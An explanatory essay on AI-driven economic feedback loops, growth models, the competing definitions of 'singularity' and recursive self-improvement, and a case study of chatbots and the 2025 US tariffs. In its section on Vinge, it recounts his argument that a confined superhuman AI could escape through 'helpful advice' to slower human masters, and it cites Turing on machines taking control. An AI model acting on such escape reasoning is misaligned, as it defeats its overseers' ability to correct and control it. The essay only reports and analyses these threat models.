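# Feedback Loops in an AI-Driven Economy and the Meaning of "Singularity"

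## What makes a feedback loop in the economy fade, compound or accelerate?

In a feedback loop, a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now part of several such loops. Companies that sell AI services spend the revenue on computing power, which makes their next systems more capable. Programmers use AI to write software for new AI systems. Managers and officials ask AI for advice, and some of the decisions they then make affect how much AI people buy and build. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how strong these loops are. Some expect an acceleration so sharp that they call it a "singularity", a word with several meanings, while others expect change much closer to that of ordinary technology.

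Ford's *A system dynamics glossary* (2019) distinguishes reinforcing loops, which strengthen a change in either direction, from balancing loops, which counteract it. IEEE's reference page *System Dynamics* gives the standard examples. Population growth is a reinforcing loop, because a larger population has more births and so grows further. A thermostat creates a balancing loop by turning on the heating when a room cools. A reinforcing loop can also drive a decline. If an AI company's revenue falls, it buys fewer chips, its next product improves less, and revenue may fall again.

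Most real systems contain both reinforcing and balancing loops, and their relative strength shifts. When a reinforcing loop dominates at first and a balancing loop takes over later, growth follows an S-shaped curve, starting out exponential and then flattening towards a maximum.

### Loop gain

Calling a loop reinforcing gives the direction of the push that comes back, but not its size. Suppose an AI company receives an extra $100 million and spends it on chips. By the time those chips wear out, the services running on them have earned $50 million that the company would not otherwise have had. The loop gain is the push that returns after one trip divided by the original push, here 0.5. The company spends the $50 million on chips as well and gets back $25 million, then $12.5 million, and so on. Mathematicians call such a sum a geometric series. For any gain *g* between zero and one, the total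 effect is the original push multiplied by

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the effect of the original $100 million, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, to $1 billion. Both loops are reinforcing, but they fade because each return is smaller than the one before. With a gain of 1.1, the returns are $110 million, $121 million, about $133 million and so on, each 10 per cent larger than the last, and the total grows without limit.

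The multiplier is very sensitive to the gain when the gain is near one. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.55 lifts the multiplier from 2 to about 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 lifts it from 10 to 20. Anyone who can measure a gain near one only to within about a tenth will learn little about the loop, including whether it fades at all. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) raises a similar worry about AI that improves AI, because the loops behave very differently on either side of their borderlines and measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

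Gain also doesn't measure how long one trip round a loop takes, which Ord calls the "generation time". He illustrates it with the howl of a microphone placed too near a speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel between them. A gain of 1.1 produces growth of 10 per cent a year if each trip takes a year, but more than triples the quantity in a year if each trip takes a month.

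A gain can also spread beyond where it started. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, contrasts AI with electric lights. Lights changed daily life, but people who had them did not keep buying more and more in a self-sustaining loop.

### Elasticity

The chip example was easy because the input and output were both measured in dollars. Most links in AI's feedback loops connect different kinds of things, such as chips to capability or capability to revenue. Economists compare these using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with other inputs held fixed. If 1 per cent more computing power raises a company's revenue by 0.5 per cent, the elasticity of revenue to computing power is 0.5.

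The effect of a price cut on a feedback loop depends on the size of one link, which is how much more customers buy in response. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that the company cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its models, by 80 per cent in July 2026. Customers must then buy five times as much for revenue from that model to hold steady. The price cut brings in more money for chips if they buy ten times as much, but less if they buy only three times as much.

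*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities of its links. For example, links of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 give a loop strength of 0.2. A single link near zero makes the whole loop weak, however strong the other links are. Bottlenecks weaken loops this way in the paper's models. When an input that is hard to replace, such as human researchers, data or computing power for experiments, becomes scarce, extra AI capability adds less and less to research, and the elasticity of that link falls.

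### The growth equation

The geometric series follows one push. For the growth of a whole system, much of the literature on AI and growth relies on a single equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is the quantity that feeds on itself, such as economic output or the efficiency of AI software. The left-hand side is *A*'s yearly increase, and *k* sets the pace. The exponent *r* is an elasticity, meaning that when *A* is 1 per cent larger, its yearly increase is *r* per cent larger. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *kA*^(*r* − 1). As *A* rises, the growth rate falls if *r* is below one, stays constant if *r* equals one, and rises if *r* is above one.

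If *k* = 0.1 a year and *A* starts at 1, growth begins at 10 per cent a year whatever the value of *r*.

| *r* | Years until *A* = 2 | Years until *A* = 4 | Years until *A* = 8 | Growth rate at *A* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 20 | 36.6 | 5% a year |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 | 10% a year |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 40% a year |

With *r* = 0.5 the quantity never stops growing, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the previous one. With *r* = 1 it doubles every 6.9 years for ever, which is exponential growth. With *r* = 2 the doublings take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25. Those times add up to ten years however many of them there are, so *A* goes to infinity at year ten. A date of that kind is a finite-time singularity, and growth in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last is hyperbolic. (Whether anything physical could follow the curve to its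 end is a separate matter.)

Even when *r* is above one, dramatic change can be far off. With *r* = 1.1 and the same starting point, the modeled quantity takes 100 years to reach infinity, and its first doubling takes 6.7 years, compared with 6.9 under exponential growth.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note from an institute in Oxford, makes the same point without calculus. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output a year and people reinvest a tenth of the output. Inputs grow by 2 units, or 1 per cent. If inputs later reach 400 units and produce 40 units of output, reinvestment adds 4 units, so the loop still operates but growth stays at 1 per cent. If the 400 units instead produce 80, growth rises to 2 per cent, and if 800 then produce 320, it rises to 4 per cent. Forethought also uses the letter *r*, for the number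 of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. This *r* has the same threshold of one, but away from the threshold it can differ from the exponent in the growth equation, so estimates of the two are not interchangeable.

### Two thresholds at one

A loop with a gain above one grows, but its growth rate rises only if *r* is also above one. With a gain of 1.1 and a fixed generation time, a loop grows by 10 per cent on every trip, which is exponential growth (*r* = 1). For the growth rate to rise as the system gets bigger, each trip must return proportionally more than the last, or the trips must get shorter. Showing that AI improves AI, and even that the improvements compound, is therefore not enough to show acceleration.

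The published terms are confusing here. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth with a total elasticity below one as "fizzling out", although in the equation with *r* = 0.5 the quantity keeps rising without limit and only its growth rate declines. They also use "loop gain" for a product of two elasticities that is part of their test for acceleration, which is the same kind of test as the one based on *r*.

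That test requires inputs from outside the loop, such as human labour or purchased computing power, to stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining only if the growth rate rises under that condition, since the growth rate of AI capability could otherwise rise for years just from investors adding money faster and faster. When they model chips and data as part of the loop, several quantities accumulate together, so no single exponent describes the system. They instead calculate one number for all the loops together (the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix of elasticities), and the threshold is again one.

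Forethought's historical example is human population. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. An *r* above one produces shrinking doubling times like these. Population growth has since slowed, and Forethought argues that accelerating growth is in practice always part of an S-curve. The equation treats *r* as a constant to make it solvable. In an economy *r* can change, so an estimate of it describes the period and the range of *A* from which the data came.

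### Three loops through the economy

In the decision loop, advice or choices by AI change the economy or policy, and those changes alter how people deploy AI, which affects later decisions. Suppose a city's transport department asks an AI system how to reduce bus delays. The system recommends automated scheduling, the city buys it, and the scheduler produces detailed data on every route. Officials use AI to analyse the data for next year's plan, which may recommend more automation. This cycle adds to the loop gain only to the extent that the advice made a difference. If the city would have bought the scheduler anyway, the gain from this advice is zero, however much AI the city ends up using. The effect of advice is harder to judge in real cases. OpenAI lists its finance department among the teams that have made agentic tools (AI that carries out multi-step tasks) a primary part of their work.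 That puts AI close to decisions about spending on AI, but OpenAI does not claim that the tools changed any of those decisions.

In the investment loop, AI's revenue, or the expectation of it, pays for computing power that makes AI more capable. A company trains a better model, more customers pay for it, the company and its investors buy more chips, and the next model is better again. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* calls this a "flywheel" and adds that "the cycle compounds". This is a company's account of its own business, and it establishes the loop's direction but doesn't give its gain. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop can run through the revenue of one firm or the output of a whole economy, and they think the firm-level loop is clearly under way already.

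In the research loop, AI helps with AI research and so produces better AI. OpenAI says that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped optimise the software that serves its models to customers, and that this reduced serving costs by 20 per cent. The same money can then serve 25 per cent more usage. If OpenAI gives the spare computing power to its researchers, the result is better AI and the loop closes. If it sells the capacity to customers, the benefit passes into the investment loop instead. One improvement can feed both loops, which makes it hard to attribute growth to either.

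### Software, chip design and physical production

AI can improve AI through software, chip design, or the physical production of chips and of the robots that might one day make them. The time each round of improvement takes varies widely. Ord estimates that redesigning an AI agent's scaffold (the program around a model that manages its tools and instructions) takes seconds, improving pretraining (the long first stage of a model's training) takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. 80,000 Hours expects a loop in algorithms to play out within months if it takes off, and loops through hardware and robots to take five to twenty years. Software and hardware also affect each other. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), written for OpenAI, describes software that gets more out of each chip and hardware designed around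 the company's own workloads.

Forethought guesses that the slow loops are more likely to accelerate than the fast one. It gives software alone about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining accelerating progress, chip design about 65 per cent, and physical production about 80 per cent. Production gets the highest figure because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which already puts *r* at one. Any improvement in the robots' design pushes it higher, though scarcer raw materials could pull it back down. Software has no such baseline, because doubling the research effort may or may not double the quality. Forethought calls these figures rough and sets aside regulation and other human limits. For production, it also assumes robots that can build chip factories without people, which no company has.

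Even with a short generation time, the software loop still depends on slower loops. Ord considers an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold while the model inside stays the same. Each redesign may take only seconds, but he expects the improvements to run out quickly, and a better model takes months to train.

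## What have people meant by "the singularity"?

The growth equation defines a singularity exactly, as a date at which a quantity goes to infinity. Most of the people who popularized the word meant something else, and some used it in several senses within the same essay.

### A remark in an obituary

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through a sentence in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) for his friend and colleague. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which together seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Later writers often credit the word to von Neumann, but the sentence is Ulam's paraphrase and doesn't show which of them chose the word.

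In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. If Ulam meant the term technically, it fits a breakdown of familiar patterns better than endless growth. A singularity in his sense requires accelerating change and then an end to human life as people know it, but not intelligent machines.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the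 machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), turned this into an argument with explicit premises. He argued that people will build AI as intelligent as a human, that this AI will lead to "AI+", which is more intelligent than any human, and that AI+ will lead to "AI++", whose lead over the cleverest person is at least as large as that person's lead over a mouse. Each premise includes the condition that nothing, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, gets in the way.

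Chalmers gets from AI+ to AI++ by relying on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which says that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of definitions from 28 publications, includes this thesis. Good had no such premise, and without one, his conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion does not follow.

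Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor that is 20 per cent more capable. The successor manages an improvement of only 10 per cent, the next machine 5 per cent, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine in this line designs a better one, for ever, just as Good assumed. Yet no machine in the line is ever more than about 46 per cent more capable than the first. If the gain instead stays at 20 per cent, the tenth successor is about six times as capable as the first machine and the fiftieth about 9,100 times. Good's premise is true in both cases, so it can't be what decides between them. (Nor does it give the generation time, and fifty generations could take a year or a century.)

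An *r* below one in the growth equation would be a milder failure, since capability would still rise without limit. Cunningham and colleagues challenge Good by name, writing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or a bottleneck weakens the loop. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more research effort.

Good's forecast could still be right. If AI contributes enough to research to outweigh the diminishing returns, something like his intelligence explosion would happen. But that depends on quantities that researchers would have to measure, because they don't follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

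### Vinge's essay

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "the Singularity" a proper noun. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks of computers and their users might do so, people might merge so closely with their machines that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

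Superhuman intelligence was essential to Vinge's definition of the singularity. Without it, he thought, ordinary progress would produce more technical advances than people could absorb. He distinguished his idea from the one in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann because von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress.

Vinge made at least three claims about what would follow. First, the new minds would create still more intelligent minds on ever shorter timescales, which is Good's explosion. Second, the change would be a point at which "our models must be discarded", so no one could foresee what came after it. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate. Third, the change would be a runaway "beyond any hope of control", and the kind of machine Good described would be no more a tool of humans than humans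 are tools of rabbits.

Vinge concluded that physically confining a superhuman intelligence is impractical. If you were locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, he argued, then over years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. This assumes that the masters want your advice and act on it, so the argument's strength depends on how much they rely on the advice and how well they can check it.

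The worry that machines will take control predates Vinge's use of the word "singularity". In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to quickly surpass human powers and, at some stage, "to take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments).

### Accelerating change, and a longer list

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), based his version on a long-term trend he calls the "law of accelerating returns". As Anders Sandberg summarises it in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, each stage of evolution, biological or technological, produces methods that help create the next, so progress is exponential. Success also attracts more resources, which makes the exponential growth rate itself grow exponentially. When one method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limit, another takes over and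 the trend continues.

This definition requires a pattern of change over time but doesn't single out an event. An exponential curve has no special point, because a quantity that doubles every two years does so throughout. Kurzweil's faster version, in which the growth rate also rises, still gives a finite value on every date.

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, tried to separate the different ideas the word had come to cover. He described three schools of thought: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself). He thought the modest forms of the three support one another. These hold that technology feeds on itself, that minds better than human would make the future very strange, and that such minds could improve themselves.

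In their strong forms, the three schools tend to contradict one another. Strong accelerating change holds that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. The strong event horizon view holds that the world after superhuman AI is absolutely unpredictable. The strong intelligence explosion view holds that progress speeds up abruptly once machines do the thinking. Anyone who forecasts the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI therefore contradicts both the event horizon and intelligence explosion schools.

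Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature. Several match those already described: accelerating change, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, and a horizon past which nobody can predict. The others include technology that helps to improve technology, a shift to a new form of organisation (as when single cells combined into animals), a crisis brought on by growing complexity, and "infinite progress", in which the rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg says few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible, but he complains that critics assume every technological singularity is of this kind and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

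Some writers have used "singularity" in a sense nearly opposite to the others, for the inflexion point of an S-curve, where change is fastest and begins to slow down. Yudkowsky objected that this definition comes with no argument, because nothing in particular follows from reaching that point. Because the word is used in these opposing senses, two people could also agree that "the singularity" has arrived while one expects change to speed up and the other expects it to slow down.

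### The economists' versions

Economists have mostly defined the singularity by the growth of output, which avoids having to define intelligence. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson used the term for an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, followed by very rapid change. In the passage that Cunningham quotes, Hanson expected a world economy that doubles about every 15 years to start doubling somewhere between every week and every month. Doubling every month multiplies output by 4,096 in a year. Hanson's singularity is a change from one growth rate to a far higher one. Growth could be steady after that, and nothing has to approach infinity.

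In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, a rate at which output doubles in just under four years. Other authors use a threshold of 30 per cent for "explosive growth", but they do not all measure it the same way. Tom Davidson (2021) required gross world product, the total output of all countries, to grow by more than 30 per cent in a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2024) required it to exceed its highest earlier level by more than 30 per cent, so a rebound from a deep slump does not count.

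A threshold like this is easy to check, but passing it reveals little about the process behind the growth. An economy growing at a constant 25 per cent a year would exceed Nordhaus's threshold without accelerating. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano instead looked at the path of growth. He asked whether world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If it does, he calls the takeoff "slow", although doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would feel fast to the people living through it.

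Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) drew the distinction that most later economists use. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

In a Type I explosion, the growth rate eventually passes any given figure, but output is finite at every date. For example, if growth is 3 per cent this year and rises by one percentage point every year, it reaches 13 per cent after ten years and 103 per cent after a hundred. The growth equation gives a Type II explosion for any constant *r* above one.

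*Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) lists four effects AI might have on growth. AI could lower the growth rate, or raise it permanently, as the Industrial Revolution did when it took global growth from near zero to over 2 per cent a year. It could also produce a Type I or a Type II explosion. Trammell and Korinek add that basic physics rules out both a Type II explosion and everlasting exponential growth. They ask whether growth could resemble one of these paths for a time, until land, energy or some other limit stops it. They mostly avoid the word "singularity" because people use it in so many ways.

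The permanent rise and the Type I explosion can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), the later version of their review, describes an economy in which machines can do all the work and designers keep making them more productive. The number of machines doubles in the first year and triples in the second, so the growth rate keeps climbing. If production also needs land, which nobody can make more of, growth settles at a constant rate. But if land earns 5 per cent of income, that rate is more than ten times the old one. Growth that started at 2 per cent a year would then pass Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent without being an explosion of either type.

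### The same trouble with "recursive self-improvement"

People now use "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI that improves AI, just as loosely. In a note published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two economists who also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sort the uses of the term by how much each requires.

The loosest use counts any case in which a model's abilities help improve models. The note attributes this use to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and to Elon Musk, among others. By that standard, recursive self-improvement has already happened, since OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to cut the cost of serving its models would qualify. So would engineers' long-standing use of computers to design better computers. Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost any technology in history could be described as contributing to its own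 improvement.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic describe recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. They say that AI is "not there yet".

Acceleration and autonomy are separate conditions. A laboratory with no human staff could run into diminishing returns and improve its AI more slowly each year, while one with thousands of human researchers could speed up every year because of the AI they use. Clark has since acknowledged two possibilities, a "maximalist" version with full autonomy and a "prosaic" one in which AI brings a compounding speedup to the laboratories' own work.

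People also disagree about what "self" refers to. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* separates an "easy" form, in which AI systems replace human AI researchers and build other, better AI systems, from a "hard" form, in which a system rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found that labels such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" are used for very different ambitions, from a system revising its own answer to one carrying out AI research.

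Even the meaning of "intelligence explosion" has changed. Good described an explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind, but he didn't mention infinity. Cunningham and colleagues define the term as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) use "software intelligence explosion" to mean several years of AI progress compressed into one. An economist who denies that an intelligence explosion is possible and an AI researcher who predicts one within the decade could therefore agree about what will happen.

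### Five definitions

Five definitions cover most of what these writers had in mind.

| Definition | What would satisfy it | Closest sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | A quantity reaches infinity at a finite date | Type II explosion; "infinite progress" in Sandberg's list |
| Growth | The growth rate of the economy rises and stays higher | Hanson; Nordhaus (with a bar of 20 per cent); Type I explosion |
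| Intelligence-explosion | AI systems design better successors at a rising pace until they far surpass the most capable people | Good; Chalmers |
| Prediction-horizon | Forecasts that used to work fail, and nobody can find a method that replaces them | Ulam; Vinge |
| Loss-of-control | People who try to stop or correct AI systems repeatedly fail, and cannot regain the ability | Turing; Vinge |

Nobody could observe the mathematical singularity itself, because every measurement is finite. The nearest evidence would be a long run of doubling times, each shorter than the last by the same fraction, but growth that later slowed could produce the same run. A mathematical singularity in economic output requires the growth rate to rise beforehand, but it doesn't require intelligent machines. In the economist Michael Kremer's model, which Sandberg describes, more people produce more inventions, more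 inventions feed more people, and the population goes to infinity at a finite date without AI.

The growth definition is the least demanding of the five, and the Industrial Revolution met it. Growth has to stay higher, so one-off gains don't count. If AI makes an economy 10 per cent more productive over five years, growth is about two percentage points higher during those years and then returns to its earlier rate, although people stay richer. A lasting rise from 3 to 6 per cent would qualify, though it would fall far short of Nordhaus's threshold and of either type of explosion. Such a rise would not require AI more intelligent than people. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines.

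An intelligence explosion might barely change the economy's growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones lag, perhaps for lack of data about practical work. An intelligence explosion also doesn't entail loss of control by definition. Good's proviso about a docile machine would be pointless if no ultraintelligent machine could be docile. Vinge thought that none would stay docile, but he had to argue for this because it doesn't follow from the definition.

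A prediction horizon depends on what someone is trying to predict. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of the idea with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it did. But a beginner who couldn't predict any of its moves could still have predicted that Deep Blue would beat them. Prediction horizons and fast growth can also occur separately. A war or a financial crisis can make the future hard to predict without fast growth, and if total output reliably doubled every four years, it would be easy to forecast, whatever happened to individual industries.

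Control is lost only if a failure persists when people with the authority to intervene try to stop it, so a single fault that engineers then fix doesn't count. The definition doesn't require minds far superior to ours, though Vinge expected loss of control to come from them. Suppose a government hands its tax, welfare and purchasing decisions to AI and lets the staff who used to make them leave. After some years, no official may be able to check the decisions, overrule them or do without the system. The economy might still be growing at 2 per cent a year, and the AI might be no more intelligent than the officials it replaced.

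## Can decisions made with AI's help increase the use of AI?

A company might buy AI software because a chatbot recommended it. A government might change the price of computer chips by adopting a tariff that a chatbot suggested. Either could start a decision loop, but the loop is complete only if the effect influences later decisions.

### Three conditions for a decision loop

A decision loop exists only if all of these hold:

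1. Influence: the AI's output changed the decision, so that without it people would have chosen differently.
2. Deployment: the decision changed what AI can do, or where and how much people use it.
3. Return: the changed AI pushes later decisions in the same direction.

Suppose 100 companies ask an AI system how to cut the cost of customer service, and 40 of them buy an AI product. If 30 would have bought one anyway, the advice accounts for ten purchases. Suppose the extra AI use at those ten companies then leads to three additional purchases elsewhere. The loop gain is 0.3, and if it stays the same in later rounds, the advice leads to about 14 purchases in total. Counting every purchase that followed a conversation with an AI system would put the initial effect at 40 instead of ten. If the ten companies regret their purchases and warn others off, the advice leads to fewer purchases elsewhere,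 and the loop is a balancing one.

Influence is usually the hardest condition to check. A chat log can prove that an official asked a question, but not what the official would have done without the answer. Researchers can get closer by giving AI advice to a random half of a group of managers and comparing the two halves' decisions. The problem is smaller when software makes the decision itself, as when a program sets a shop's prices, although someone still has to estimate what price a person would have set. (AI that chooses research directions inside an AI laboratory could also meet all three conditions, but that is part of the research loop.)

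### The April 2025 tariffs

On 2 April 2025, President Donald Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on imports from most of the world. People soon noticed that popular chatbots, when asked for a simple way to set such tariffs, gave almost the same formula the White House had used. If officials had taken the formula from a chatbot, AI would have helped set the price of a large share of US imports, possibly including the hardware that AI runs on.

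The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) explained the method in *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*. It looked for the tariff that would bring US trade with each country into balance. Let *m* be US imports from a country and *x* US exports to it. USTR assumed that each percentage point of tariff raises import prices by 0.25 per cent (a parameter called φ), and that each 1 per cent rise in import prices cuts imports by 4 per cent (ε). A ten-point tariff would then raise prices by 2.5 per cent and cut imports by 10 per cent. To remove the whole deficit, *m* − *x*, the tariff has to be

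tariff = (*m* − *x*) / (ε × φ × *m*)

Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) points out that the two parameters cancel, because four times 0.25 is one. This leaves the trade deficit divided by imports. Confino (2025), a reporter at Fortune, calculated that for the European Union, a deficit of $235.6 billion divided by imports of $605.8 billion gives 39 per cent. The White House halved this and arrived at a tariff of 20 per cent.

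*Vibe Governing*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes asking the major chatbots for "an easy way" to calculate tariffs that would put the US on an even playing field over its trade deficit, with a minimum of 10 per cent, and getting remarkably similar answers. In a separate test by The Verge, reported by Fortune (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok mostly gave versions of the deficit formula. Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI* reports a warning from Grok that the plan could defeat its own purpose, and *Vibe Governing* found that the models' answers discouraged using the formula, so anyone who took it from a chatbot would have had to ignore part of the answer.

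### Why the resemblance proves little

The question in these tests contains most of the answer, because there are few easy calculations based on trade deficits, and dividing the deficit by imports is perhaps the most obvious. Chatbots and officials could also have drawn on the same source. According to The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump’s whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025), the formula strikingly resembles a method that Trump's adviser Peter Navarro published during the first Trump administration. Strange Loop Canon traces the idea back to a 2011 book by Navarro. Chatbots learn from published text, so a published method could appear in both their answers and a White House memo even if neither came from the other.

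The resemblance is weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose officials who consulted a chatbot would reach this formula nine times in ten, and officials who wanted a simple rule but used no AI would reach it six times in ten. Someone who initially saw a 20 per cent chance that officials had used a chatbot should raise that to about 27 per cent after learning of the resemblance. The resemblance would be much stronger evidence if people rarely thought of the formula on their own.

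The administration's own accounts, collected by the Washington think tank AEI, don't establish whether AI was used. The White House first credited the Council of Economic Advisers, whose chairman, Stephen Miran, then said the formula came from "someone else in the administration". Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, pointed to USTR, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied any involvement. An official could have asked a chatbot, but none of these accounts includes a prompt, a chat log or a witness to AI use.

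Even a chat log would not establish that a chatbot influenced the tariffs. The Post reports that aides from several agencies spent weeks preparing options, many of them more sophisticated, and that Trump personally picked the simple formula. He had already promised reciprocal tariffs in his campaign, so a chatbot could at most have changed which tariffs the US imposed, not whether it imposed them. It had no effect if Navarro's method would have been among the options anyway.

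### What the tariffs did to the cost of AI hardware

The tariffs could have had a large effect on AI, because the US imports most of the computers in its data centres. The April order exempted semiconductors from the start. But Goldman (2025) reported in *Here’s why tariff shock could hit AI’s data center boom* that the AI industry was still exposed. Most of the graphics chips that AI uses reach the US already assembled into computers, so the exemption for bare chips did not cover them.

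That exposure lasted about a week, until Trump signed a memorandum on 11 April, *Clarification of Exceptions Under Executive Order 14257*, that exempted more electronics. EY's *US exempts certain electronic products from tariffs* (2025) lists data-processing machines, solid-state storage and semiconductor components among the exempt goods, and notes that importers could reclaim duties they had paid on these goods after 5 April.

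Later in 2025, the economics newsletter Apricitas calculated in *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* that without this exemption, importers of computers and parts would have paid an extra $8.9 billion that year at the baseline tariff of 10 per cent, or $19.2 billion at the rates for each country. It concludes that the AI boom "would simply be impossible" under the tariffs that car manufacturers face. That seems too strong. US investment in computers and related equipment was running at nearly $250 billion a year, and tariff costs of the size it calculated would more plausibly have slowed this spending than stopped it.

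Whether the tariffs helped or hurt AI depends on what they are compared with. If the alternative was tariffs on every import, the exemption made AI much cheaper to build. If the alternative was no April tariffs, the exemption only restored the earlier tariff treatment of most computers, while the transformers, switches and batteries that data centres need for their electricity became more expensive. The exemption also changed relative prices. Apricitas gives the example of an aerospace factory, where tariffs apply to the imported machinery but not to a data centre's computers. An investor choosing between the two had a new reason to prefer the data centre, which could increase AI's share of investment even if AI had not become cheaper.

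A later tariff shows how much larger the effect could be. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on a narrow range of advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 (Buchwald and Eadicicco 2026, *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips*, CNN). Data centres again had an exemption, which covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that US importers paid hardly any of this duty on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units they brought in between January and June 2026.

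By August 2026 that exemption was under review. The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* sets out a technology trade association's calculation of what removing it would cost. Computing equipment accounts for 78 per cent of spending on a data centre, and 80 per cent of that equipment is imported. A 25 per cent tariff would therefore add 0.78 × 0.80 × 25, or 15.6 per cent, to the cost of a data centre. The association expects that about a fifth of the AI data-centre capacity planned for 2026 to 2030 would be cancelled, delayed or moved abroad as a result. The association's members include companies that would pay the tariff, and The Next Web notes that the 80 per cent is an estimate. Still, the calculation shows that a tariff decision can greatly affect how much AI a country builds. The January duty rests on a different law from the April tariffs and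 is unrelated to their formula, so it cannot count as an effect of any advice a chatbot gave in April.

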